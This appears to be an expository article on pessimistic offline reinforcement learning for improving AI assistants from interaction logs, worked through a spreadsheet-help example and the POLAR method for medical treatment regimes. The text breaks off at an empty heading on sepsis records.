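# Improving AI assistants from interaction logs with pessimistic offline learning

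## Learning from a log that cannot be extended

The developer of an AI assistant built on a language model can keep a log of what the assistant saw in each conversation, what it replied, and how the user reacted, whether with a thumbs-up, an irritated rephrasing or silence. Offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to find a better way of acting from such a log alone, with no further trials. Its pessimistic form ranks candidate ways of acting by a cautious estimate of how well each would do, so a candidate with little evidence behind it ranks low even if its few results look good.

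This restriction exists because the algorithm's decisions affect people. Most reinforcement learning has historically run in simulators, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. But as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, a student or a customer, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones will tend to make its worst choices early, when it has the least data. Medicine has long faced this problem. Hospital records show which treatments doctors gave and what followed, but nobody can rerun the decisions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a pessimistic method for this setting in *POLAR*.

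Developers already train commercial assistants on logs. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its developers trained it on offline logs, released it to thousands of daily users, and then compared it with its predecessor in a four-week live trial.

### What the log contains

Suppose users often ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula that returns an error. The assistant can begin in one of three ways. Strategy A gives a corrected formula immediately. Strategy B first asks one question about the sheet. Strategy C withholds the formula and helps the user find the error. The log holds 5,404 of these requests, and the old assistant used A in 5,000 of them, B in 400 and C in 4. Each user left a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

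The *history* is everything recorded in the conversation before the current decision, here the request, the pasted formula and any earlier turns. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for each history. "Always ask first" and "ask first half the time" are both policies. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the logged actions, here the old assistant. Judging by the counts, it chose A with probability 0.925, B with 0.074 and C with 0.0007. The *propensity* of a logged action is the probability with which the behaviour policy chose it, given the history, so every logged clarifying question in this example has a propensity of 0.074.

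The *reward* is a number for how the reply turned out, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Real reactions are less clear-cut. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had to infer approval or annoyance from what users wrote next in two public collections of conversations, and they got mixed results when using those signals to improve a model. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward if the developer used it. If 62% of all such users would give a thumbs-up to an immediate answer, the policy "always A" has a value of 0.62. In a longer conversation, the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each turn.

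One can estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run by reweighting the log. The *importance weight* of a logged action is the new policy's probability of that action divided by its propensity. For a policy that uses A half the time and B half the time, each logged B gets a weight of 0.5/0.074, or about 6.8, and each logged A gets a weight of about 0.54. If B's average rating in the log is 0.66 and A's is 0.62, the weighted average over the whole log is 0.64, the expected rating for an even mixture of the two. Over several turns, the weights multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight is 2 after one turn and 1,024 after ten, and the estimate then depends mostly on a handful of conversations.

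*Coverage* is how well the log represents the histories and actions that a given policy would produce. The log covers "always A" very well, but for "always C" it has only four conversations, each with a weight of 1,351, to represent everyone. Strategy C is therefore untested behaviour, and the log has only partial coverage, because it represents some policies well and others hardly at all. Medical records are similarly uneven, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to clinical guidelines, physicians' preferences and limited resources. The problem is worse with free text, so the example of three strategies is a large simplification. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) require that the behaviour policy give some probability to anything the new policy would do. They call this often implausible for written replies, because in any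 one context the old system produces only a tiny fraction of what it could write.

The example also assumes that the old assistant's choice between A, B and C did not depend on anything that affects ratings but is missing from the log. If it had asked questions mainly of patient users, B's average rating would overstate how well B works for users in general.

### Why the best average misleads

Three of the four users who were given strategy C gave it a thumbs-up, so its mean rating is 0.75, compared with 0.66 for B and 0.62 for A. A developer who chooses the strategy with the highest mean will release C, the coaching version.

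Four ratings are very weak evidence. If only 40% of users would like being coached, a sample of four would still contain three or more thumbs-up about 18% of the time. A real assistant also has many rarely tried behaviours, and a developer who picks the one with the highest average rating is likely to pick one whose few ratings were high by luck. With ten behaviours that would each please only 40% of users, each tried four times, the chance that at least one averages 0.75 or better is about 86%.

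A larger log does not fix this by itself. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give a simple construction in which the best option always yields a reward of 0.5, while each of the others yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. An inferior option that appears in the log only once, with a reward of 1, looks perfect. They prove that for any log size of 500 or more, there is a problem of this general kind in which the best option makes up over 90% of the log, yet choosing the option with the highest average reward still falls short of the best option, in expectation, by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

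If the developer could have kept experimenting, the mistake would have done little harm. After a few hundred more people received coaching, its average rating would have settled near the true level. Algorithms that learn from live interactions often rely on this correction and favour the option with the highest *upper* bound, since an uncertain option is worth trying. With a fixed log, the developer doesn't discover the mistake until after release.

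### The cautious estimate

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says how far an average can plausibly stray. For *n* independent ratings between 0 and 1, the observed mean lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and the expression reduces to about √(1.84/n). Pessimism subtracts this half-width from each average and picks the strategy with the highest result. The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty.

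| Strategy | Logged uses | Mean rating | Half-width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer at once | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.019 | 0.60 |
| B, ask first | 400 | 0.66 | 0.068 | 0.59 |
| C, coach the user | 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| B, if the log held more uses | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.030 | 0.63 |

Pessimism therefore keeps A. The algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse uses the same formula but widens each interval slightly so that all the intervals hold at once. For three strategies, the half-widths become 0.022, 0.077 and 0.77, and the order stays the same. The algorithm gives any option that never occurs in the log an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, which puts it last.

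The rule eliminates C, as intended. C's lower bound of 0.07 means that four ratings are too few to rule out that users would hate coaching, not that we should expect them to.

B is probably better than A. If ratings are 0 or 1 and one starts with no leaning either way, the usual normal approximation puts the probability at about 95%. A pessimistic method still rejects B because 400 uses are too few. About 530 uses with the same average rating would be enough for it to choose B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this drawback in general terms, noting that the resulting policy avoids thinly covered regions even where their true value might be high.

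Some of the loss comes from the choice of interval. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it holds for any ratings between 0 and 1. The normal approximation, which is reasonable at 400 uses (though not at 4), gives lower bounds of about 0.614 for B and 0.607 for A, so a pessimistic developer would choose B from the existing log. Two developers who both apply pessimism at the 95% level could therefore release different assistants because they computed their intervals differently.

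With no penalty, the rule picks the option with the best average. As the penalty grows without limit, the rule picks the option that appears most often in the log, which amounts to imitating the old assistant. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in problems like this one, no single penalty size is best for every log. When the best option makes up more than half of the log, the error from imitation shrinks exponentially as the log grows, but a penalty large enough to match that rate does badly on more mixed logs.

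### Coverage of one policy instead of all

The guarantee behind pessimism has a short proof, shown here on the example. If all three intervals contain the true values, the chosen strategy's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as A's, because the rule picks the strategy with the highest lower bound. A's lower bound is at most two half-widths below A's true value, so the chosen strategy can be worse than A by at most 2 × 0.022 = 0.044.

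The same argument with B as the comparison gives a maximum loss of about 0.155. With C it gives 1.55, which is no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. In each case the bound depends only on the uncertainty about the comparison strategy, however little data the log contains on the others. A developer who picks the strategy with the best average has no such protection, because one badly measured strategy can lead to a bad choice.

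Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a single number for each policy. For every history and action they divide how often the policy would produce it by how often it appears in the log, and they take the largest of these ratios. "Always A" has a ratio of 1.08, "always B" one of 13.5, and "always C" one of 1,351. Jiang and Xie state the general result for decisions over many steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss against a comparison policy is at most proportional to

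√( coverage ratio / size of the log ).

The ratio in this formula is the worst among all the candidate policies for ordinary learning (*all-policy coverage*), and that of the comparison policy alone for pessimistic learning (*single-policy coverage*). Both results also assume that the functions used to estimate value can represent it.

The difference is very large in conversation. With three options per turn and ten turns, there are 59,049 possible sequences of choices, even if the user's replies never vary. Jiang and Xie note that in a branching problem like this, the worst ratio is at least the number of sequences, whatever log one collects. All-policy coverage is therefore infeasible, but single-policy coverage only requires the log to contain plenty of what one decent policy would do.

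The comparison policy can be any policy that the log covers well, so the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy will do about as well as the best of these. If everything in the log is mediocre, the learned policy can be mediocre and still satisfy the theorem.

There is also a serious argument that pessimism is no more justified than other rules. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared choosing by the lower bound, the plain average and the upper bound, and showed that when the number of uses of each option is fixed, all three have nearly the same worst case. No rule does best on every log. For example, if the old system tried only the bad options often, the lower-bound rule picks a bad option while the upper-bound rule picks a good one.

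The case for pessimism rests on how often the log should suit each rule. The lower-bound rule needs many uses of only one good option, whereas the upper-bound rule needs many uses of every option worse than the one it is to find. If five of ten options, drawn at random, have plentiful data, the lower-bound rule has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two options, the corresponding figure is only 50%. An assistant's log probably suits the lower-bound rule, since developers tune an assistant before release and its common replies are seldom its worst. But then the policies that the log covers well are mostly similar to the old assistant, so the improvement that the theorem guarantees may be small.

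### New replies without new reactions

Live exploration means trying new behaviours on real users to learn how they turn out. The company behind the coding tool Cursor does something close to this with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and can release the next version about five hours later. In live comparisons, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A developer who rules out live exploration gives up this evidence.

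The restriction is looser than in medicine, though, where a doctor cannot go back and give last year's patient a different drug. A developer can reopen a logged conversation, delete the reply and have a new model write another, in private and as many times as the budget allows. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to look for misbehaviour in a model before its release.

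The developer can generate new replies to logged requests, but not the user's reactions to them. Suppose the new model writes a clarifying question for each of the 5,000 requests that the old assistant met with strategy A. This produces 5,000 new examples of strategy B but no new ratings, so the number of rated examples of strategy B in the table is still 400. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formally treats the user as the part of the environment that determines what the assistant sees next. A new reply therefore lacks both a reward and the conversation history needed to write the next reply.

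Some qualities of a reply can be checked without a user. A program can test whether the corrected formula runs. Another model can grade the reply, but its grade may be a poor substitute for the user's missing reaction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty replies from real conversations in which the user had complained, with and without showing them the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and in 89% with it. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

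Those percentages are rough, because the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. The researchers also ran the test on deliberately damaged replies, where the check agreed well with people, and the same model went from 86.3% to 95.6%. So the complaint gave the model information it could not supply itself, though how much is less certain.

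Another substitute is a simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people doing customer-service tasks with an assistant to 31 language models playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered complete information early, rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, and rated it higher than people did. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

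To test how useful such simulators are for training, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model told to play a user brought no detectable gain, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. Training against a model fitted to what real users had written in a large public log raised that figure to 58.1%. Because only the simulator varied, the advantage of fitting to real data is hard to dismiss. Yet it seems at odds with the results of Zhou and colleagues, in which UserLM-8B, the published simulator whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 for resemblance. Perhaps a simulator can be useful for training on open-ended chat and still imitate airline customers poorly.

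A user simulator fitted to the log has the same gaps as the log. It could learn from 5,000 reactions to immediate answers to spreadsheet questions, but from only four reactions to coaching, plus whatever carries over from other conversations. It would produce a fluent next message from the user in either case.

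## The pessimistic method for treatment decisions, step by step

Statisticians who learn treatment rules from hospital records face the same problem as developers with a user simulator, because their model of how patients respond will predict the effect even of a treatment that doctors almost never gave. POLAR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, fits such a model, calculates how wrong each prediction could be, and lowers the reward accordingly before searching for a better policy.

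### Treatment regimes and positivity

A *dynamic treatment regime* is a policy for treating a patient over K decision points, or *stages*. It has one rule per stage for choosing the treatment based on everything recorded so far. For example, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

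POLAR lets the patient's next state depend on the whole history. Many other offline reinforcement learning methods make the *Markov assumption*, that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. This is doubtful in treatment decisions, because a low blood pressure reading means something different in a new patient than in someone who has already had three litres of fluid.

Statistical methods for learning regimes commonly assume *positivity*, which means that doctors had some chance of choosing each treatment, whatever the patient's history. If they never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, the records contain no outcomes for that combination, and computing its importance weight would require dividing by zero.

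Good medical practice violates positivity because it deliberately withholds some treatments from some patients. For example, if a guideline reserves vasopressors for patients in whom fluids have failed, no patient who recovered on fluids alone will have received them. Physicians' preferences cause a similar problem even when they only make a treatment rare. The gaps also grow with each decision, because the number of possible treatment sequences multiplies. The sepsis records to which Zhang and colleagues apply POLAR have 25 dose combinations at each of three decisions, so there are 15,625 possible sequences for 16,265 patients. Even if doctors had picked doses at random, there would be about one patient per sequence on average.

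### A model of the patient and a bound on its error

POLAR first fits a *transition model* for each stage, which gives the probability of each possible next state for a given history and action. It does so by maximum likelihood, choosing from a set of candidate models the one that makes the recorded next states most probable. In the linear version, the model is

next state = W φ(h, a) + noise

where φ(h, a) is a list of numbers describing the history h and the action a, and W is a table of weights that ridge regression (least squares with a small charge for large weights) estimates from the log. Each stage has its own W. Zhang and colleagues take the reward to be a known function of the history, the action and the next state, such as a standard score of organ function. The predicted next state therefore also gives an estimated reward, r̂.

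The next step is to calculate Γ(h, a), an upper bound on the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the true one. To get this distance, one adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of improving and the truth is 60%, the distance is 0.1 for "improves" plus 0.1 for "worsens", or 0.2. It can never exceed 2. For the linear model,

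Γ(h, a) = min{ 2, 2C √( φ(h, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(h, a) ) }, with Λ = Σᵢ φ(hᵢ, aᵢ) φ(hᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ + λI.

The sum in Λ runs over all the records in the log, and λ is the ridge penalty. Λ measures how much data the log has in each direction of the feature space, and the square root is large when φ(h, a) points in a direction that few records share. If the features only mark each record's category, the expression under the root is 1/(m + λ), where m is the number of records in that category. Γ then shrinks like 1/√m, as the half-widths did for the three spreadsheet strategies.

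With richer features, Γ also accounts for combinations that a simple count would miss. Suppose φ has two 0-or-1 entries, one for low blood pressure and one for the drug, and the log holds 1,000 patients with low pressure, all of whom received the drug. With λ = 1, the square root is 0.032 for a low-pressure patient who gets the drug and 0.71 for one who does not. Low pressure and the drug always occur together in the log, so their effects cannot be separated, and the uncertainty about withholding the drug is 22 times as large as the uncertainty about giving it.

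Features can also lower the uncertainty about actions that never occurred. If the dose enters as a number, records of low and high doses inform the prediction for a medium dose. The bound is then reliable only to the extent that effects are linear in the dose.

The constant C depends on the confidence level, the size of the noise, the smoothness of the noise distribution and the size of the true weights. An analyst does not know all of these. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for Gaussian processes, a flexible form of regression that yields a standard deviation with every prediction. In that version, Γ is proportional to the standard deviation.

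### The penalised reward and the search for a policy

POLAR replaces the estimated reward at each stage by

r̃ = r̂ − c Γ

and from then on treats the fitted model with this reward as if it were the world. The multiplier c sets the degree of pessimism. In the theorem, it equals the largest total reward still obtainable from that stage on.

An example with three stages, each with a reward between 0 and 1, shows the reason for this choice. At the first decision, an error in the predicted next state can distort the first reward by at most 1 × Γ. It can also mislead the analyst about the patient's next state, which distorts the later total by at most 2 × Γ because at most 2 points remain to be earned. These add up to 3Γ, which is the penalty at the first stage. At the last stage only one reward remains, so the penalty is Γ. An action with an estimated reward of 0.7 and a Γ of 0.2 therefore counts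 as 0.1 at the first stage and 0.5 at the last.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several values of the multiplier c and choosing one by cross-validation. This is sensible because the constants are unknown, but the theorem does not cover a multiplier chosen this way.

POLAR then looks for a policy that earns a high penalised reward in the fitted model. It uses a *soft-max* policy, which gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. All actions start out equally likely. Each round has two steps, which reinforcement learning calls the critic and the actor:

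1. The critic estimates, by simulation in the fitted model, the total penalised reward Q(h, a) that would follow from taking action a after history h and then continuing with the current policy.
2. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η Q(h, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If the Q values of two actions stay at 1.0 and 0.5 and the step size is 1, the better action's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.92 after five. When there are many possible histories, POLAR cannot store a score for each, so it fits the updated scores by regression on a sample of histories. POLAR avoids the considerable computation required by some other pessimistic methods, which solve a worst-case problem over all models that fit the data.

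### Why only the best policy's path matters

Let the *shortfall* be the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that POLAR returns, both in the real world. Zhang and colleagues split it into three terms:

- the best policy's true value minus its value in the penalised model;
- the best policy's value in the penalised model minus the learned policy's value there;
- the learned policy's value in the penalised model minus its true value.

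Suppose the best policy would earn 2.0 points over three stages but scores only 1.7 in the penalised model. If the search has succeeded, the learned policy scores at least 1.7 in that model, because the best policy was available. The penalty is large enough that the model doesn't overstate any policy's value, so the learned policy also earns at least 1.7 in reality. It therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 0.3, the amount by which the model undervalued the best policy.

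How much the method undervalues the best policy depends on Γ at the histories and actions that policy would produce. Errors elsewhere in the model cannot mislead the search, because the penalty already covers them. This extends the argument from the spreadsheet example to a sequence of decisions, and any well-covered policy can again replace the best policy in the comparison.

The full theorem holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the chance that Γ fails as a bound at any one stage:

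shortfall ≤ Σₖ bₖ × (average Γₖ under the best policy) + error of the policy search.

The search error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to K/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The other comes from inaccurate regression and grows like √T × G + T^1.5 × G², where G is the regression error per round, so more rounds do not always help, even though they require only computing time. With G = 0.001 and constants left out, the second part is 0.011 after 100 rounds and 1.1 after 10,000. The guarantee applies to the last policy of the run, which is the one a hospital would use, whereas many earlier results concern the average or the best policy found during training.

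The weight bₖ is 2cₖ plus a sum over later stages of c times the *largest* Γ anywhere at that stage. The guarantee therefore depends somewhat on coverage of other policies, because the penalties can push values in the model far below zero, which magnifies the effect of a wrong prediction. Since Γ never exceeds 2, poor coverage elsewhere can loosen the guarantee but not remove it.

For the linear model, Zhang and colleagues replace positivity by *partial coverage*. At each stage they define the coefficient

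Cₖ = max over directions u of ( average of (uᵀφ)² under the best policy ) / ( average of (uᵀφ)² in the log )

and require it to be finite. When φ just marks which action someone took, this is the coverage ratio from the spreadsheet example. The average Γ under the best policy is then of order √(Cₖ log n / n) for a log of n patients. Nobody can compute Cₖ from the log alone, because it depends on the best policy, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

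### The cost of a longer horizon

Every stage contributes an error of order 1/√n, multiplied by the reward still at stake, which can be as large as K. Adding up K stages gives a shortfall of order K²/√n. To bring it below ε, one needs a log of order

n ≈ K⁴ / ε²

apart from logarithms and constants. Going from 3 decisions to 20 multiplies this by (20/3)⁴, or about 2,000. If 10,000 records were enough for three decisions, 20 decisions would take about 20 million.

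Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any learning method, there is a problem in which the shortfall is at least of order K²/√n with probability at least 1/4. In that problem, an action at stage k is a list of k plus or minus signs, and the reward rises slightly with each sign that matches a hidden pattern. Over K stages there are K(K+1)/2 hidden signs, which is 6 for three stages and 210 for twenty. Each sign has such a small effect that a constant fraction of them cannot be determined from n records, and each wrong sign adds about 1/√n to the shortfall. The logged actions are chosen uniformly at random, so the shortfall is not caused by a behaviour policy that undersampled some actions.

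The two bounds match less closely than they appear to. The lower-bound construction is for a learner without access to the reward function, whereas POLAR has access to it. The upper bound is also inconsistent, because the supplement's proof of the sample requirement still ends with K⁶/ε². The difference seems to come from the number of features, which the derivation of K⁴ treats as fixed when bounding Γ. If that number grows in proportion to the stage, as the supplement allows and as it does in the lower-bound example, the same steps give K⁶.

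What a longer horizon costs therefore depends on the assumptions:

| Setting | Records needed | Growth from 3 to 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall as a fixed share of the maximum total reward, otherwise as in POLAR's stated result | K² | 44-fold |
| Markov state, one transition model for all stages | K³ | 300-fold |
| POLAR's stated result | K⁴ | 2,000-fold |
| POLAR with features that grow with the stage | K⁶ | 88,000-fold |

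The 44-fold figure probably suits an assistant whose users leave a single rating at the end best, because the reward at stake stays at 1 regardless of the conversation's length. The stated data requirement is much steeper with Gaussian processes. It depends on how smooth the patient's response is, and for a moderately smooth one (a decay rate of 10 in the paper's terms) it is K¹²/ε⁴. These are upper bounds, and a real problem may need far less data. But they give little reason to expect a method that works for three decisions to work for twenty on a log of similar size.

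### Penalising values, or whole policies

POLAR penalises the reward and then searches by simulation. *Pessimistic value iteration*, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, introduced, penalises the estimated value directly. It works backwards from the last stage. For each state and action it computes

estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ

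and raises the result to zero if it is negative. The action with the highest result becomes the policy's choice, its result becomes the value of the state, and the calculation moves one stage earlier. One backward pass is enough. In the linear case this Γ has the same square root as POLAR's, with a different constant, but it bounds the error in the estimated value instead of the error in the whole distribution of next states.

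The guarantee is also simpler. With high probability, the shortfall is at most twice the sum of Γ along the best policy's path. The bound doesn't involve a worst case over other actions, because values in this algorithm cannot fall below zero. With d features and good coverage of the best policy, the required sample size is of order d³K⁴/ε², so it grows with the cube of the number of features. However, the guarantee requires the Markov assumption. One can satisfy it by treating the whole history as the state, but then d is likely to grow with every stage.

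Jin, Yang and Wang make weaker assumptions than Zhang and colleagues about how the log was collected. They allow the behaviour policy to change during collection, even in response to earlier results, as long as the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. Their method would therefore suit an assistant whose developer updated it several times during collection.

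Later work has refined the penalty. A simple penalty is proportional to the largest total reward that could still follow, divided by the square root of the number of records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that one can replace that largest total with an estimate of how much the total varies. If up to 20 points remain but the outcome has a standard deviation of 2, the main part of the penalty falls to a tenth of its size. This reduction can determine whether the method accepts a developer's promising strategy when few records cover it.

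When there is only one decision to make, the method doesn't need a model of the patient. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, use known propensities instead ("overlap" is another name for positivity). For each candidate policy, they start from any rough prediction of the reward and correct it with importance-weighted errors from the records where the logged action matches the policy's choice. The estimate is right on average even if the prediction is poor. They then subtract a penalty built from the inverse propensities of the actions the policy would take, and choose the policy with the highest result. By the same argument as before, the shortfall is at most twice the best policy's penalty.

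On the spreadsheet log, the core of this penalty is 1/√5,000 for "always A", 1/√400 for "always B" and 1/√4 for "always C". The theorem multiplies this core by a factor that must be at least 58 for three fixed strategies and 95% confidence. That makes the penalty for "always A" 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for a log of this size. Theorems of this kind are a good guide to what the error depends on, but not to its size. In practice, Jin, Ren and colleagues choose the multiplier by cross-validation.

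*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) uses a simpler penalty. It is based on the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, summed over all actions and averaged over the logged contexts. For each of the spreadsheet strategies, the penalty is a multiple of the coverage ratio. It requires no estimate of variance, and an ordinary supervised-learning program can find the best policy in one run, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker than for a penalty based on variance.

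Both methods need known propensities, and Jin, Ren and colleagues leave the case of unknown ones to future work. This excludes most hospital records, because nobody recorded the probability that a doctor would choose a given dose. An assistant's replies come from a program that assigns probabilities to them, so this approach is more promising for conversation logs than for medical records, at least for single turns.

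### Accurate values can still leave the choice open

POLAR has to model what happens to the patient. Many practical algorithms instead learn only the *optimal value function*, which gives the total reward that follows each state and action if every later decision is the best one. Theorists usually assume that the set of candidate functions for such an algorithm has two properties. *Realizability* means that the set contains the true optimal value function. *Bellman completeness* means that if any candidate is used to value the next state, the function computed for one step earlier is also in the set.

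These two conditions are not enough when the log covers only the best policy. This was an open question until Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved it in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Their counterexample has only four candidate functions and a log that covers the best policy within a factor of 2.

It can be restated as a conversation. The assistant has two possible openings, which the old assistant used equally often. The safe opening leads to a point where the old assistant's usual next reply succeeds, while the other leads to a point where success depends on choosing correctly between two replies the old assistant never tried. Every conversation can still end well in principle, so the optimal value function assigns the same value to all the intermediate states and doesn't show which opening is safe.

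The only other clue is a tiny difference Δ in the immediate reward of the two openings, which takes about 1/Δ² records to detect, or on the order of 10,000 when Δ = 0.01. The learner could also try to trace which opening leads where, but the construction has so many intermediate states that the same one rarely appears twice in the log. In a longer version of the example, having complete conversations instead of separate turns does not solve this problem.

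So almost exact knowledge of the optimal values is not enough to identify which policy is safe to release. This does not contradict the theorem about POLAR, which also assumes a correct class of transition models and a valid Γ. In the counterexample, Γ would stay large along the best path until the log was very big, so POLAR's guarantee would be weak. Liu, Snyder and Wei also identify conditions that make the problem learnable again. One is a clear gap between the best action and the next best, and another is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Each must be combined with a condition that keeps the value estimates accurate.

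### What a conversation log may violate

POLAR's assumptions are reasonable for the first few decisions in an intensive care unit. With a log of conversations, several of them become doubtful.

The actions must be few and discrete, because the practical version of POLAR loops over every possible sequence of actions up to the current stage and fits separate scores for each. With three strategies and 20 turns, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. If an action is a written reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a single turn has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions. The fitting step also draws histories uniformly from the range of possible measurements, and it is unclear what a uniform draw from all possible conversations would mean.

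The stages must also be comparable across patients, so that one patient's second decision is like another's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is often not the case, even in hospitals. Conversations differ in length, and the third turn may be a clarification for one user and a goodbye for another. Since each stage has its own model, only conversations that lasted at least 15 turns provide data for the fifteenth model, and whether a user stays that long depends partly on what the assistant said.

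A known reward function is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet. Γ covers errors in predicting the next state, and it covers errors in predicting the reward only because the reward is a known function of that state. If a developer has to estimate what users like from thumbs-up ratings, POLAR's penalty does not include the error in that estimate.

The theorem also assumes the records are independent. A log usually contains many conversations with the same people, and a person's tastes carry over from one conversation to the next. Suppose 500 users contribute 20 conversations each, and ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.3. By the standard formula for clustered samples, an average over these 10,000 conversations is only as precise as an average over about 1,500 independent ones. A developer who enters 10,000 into the formula for Γ will get a penalty that is too small.

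Γ must be a valid bound for every history and action simultaneously, because we don't know in advance which ones the search will reach. For 95% confidence over 20 stages, the bound at each stage has to hold with probability 99.75%. Zhang and colleagues can prove such bounds for linear models and Gaussian processes on a modest number of measurements. In a conversation, the "next state" is the user's next message, so the transition model is a user simulator. Their proofs do not extend to a language model used as that simulator. Γ also does not protect against confounding, because it measures only a shortage of data. A large log with an unrecorded common cause produces a wrong answer even though Γ is small.

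Unlike the single-decision methods, POLAR does not need propensities for training, because its transition model uses only what happened after each action and not the probability that the doctor chose it. However, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the learned policy on hospital records with importance sampling, which divides by propensities at every stage. A policy that moves to treatments the doctors rarely chose can therefore be trained without positivity, but this evaluation becomes unreliable where the new policy differs most from the doctors' policy.

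## What the method achieved on simulated patients and hospital records

Zhang and colleagues first tested POLAR on simulated patients, for whom they had defined the response to every treatment, and then on the records of real patients.

### Simulated patients

Two numbers describe the state of a simulated patient. Each patient goes through three stages with two possible treatments at each, and the only reward comes at the end. The next state is a linear function of the current one plus noise, with separate weights for each stage and treatment. Zhang and colleagues worked out the best policy and then generated logs from a simulated doctor who gives the best treatment with probability p and the other one otherwise. They tried logs of 50 to 20,000 patients and values from 0 to 100 for c, the multiplier on the uncertainty penalty, and repeated each combination 100 times. Because they knew the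 true model, they could run each learned policy on new simulated patients and measure its value directly.

| Chance that the doctor gives the best treatment (p) | Expected uses of the other treatment per stage, in a log of 200 | Values of c that did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | Every value above 0 beat 0, at all log sizes |
| 0.75 | 50 | 50 (in logs of 200) |
| 0.55 | 90 | 0, 5 and 10 |

In the middle setting, POLAR without a penalty probably overfitted to the few patients who had received the rarer treatment, while at c = 100 it gave up too much reward to avoid uncertainty. When the doctor chose almost evenly between treatments, there was little need for a penalty, and setting c to 50 or 100 made the results worse, especially with small logs. The choice of c matters less as the log grows, because Γ, the bound on the model's error, falls in proportion to √(log n / n). Going from 200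 to 20,000 patients cuts the penalty to about a seventh.

In all three settings, the doctor's more frequent treatment is also the better one, even at p = 0.55. This helps pessimism, because a penalty on rare treatments then always favours the better treatment. At p = 0.95, simply copying the doctor's usual choice would be optimal. Zhang and colleagues think this resembles medicine, where doctors' decisions are often close to the best. They did not test a doctor who is usually wrong, in which case the penalty would favour the worse treatment until the log was large.

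POLAR also beat five other methods, most clearly when the logs were small. DTR-Q, which estimates values by regression from the last stage backwards, caught up at 100,000 patients. DTRreg takes a similar approach but uses linear models, which were too rigid. DDQN, a deep-learning method, hardly improved with more data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method ignoring the patient's history, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in this simulation the next state depends only on the current state, the treatment and the stage. MILO stays close to the logged behaviour, which limits how much it can improve on that behaviour.

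The comparison with MOPO is the most informative because MOPO also penalises uncertainty. MOPO fell behind because it fits one transition model for all stages, while the simulated patients follow a different one at each. POLAR's lead over MOPO is therefore evidence for modelling the stages separately. The evidence for pessimism is that POLAR did better with a penalty than without one. POLAR also benefited from using a linear model of the right form. It kept its lead when Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a Gaussian process, but that put it at only a slight disadvantage, since a Gaussian process can approximate a linear function well.

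### Sepsis records

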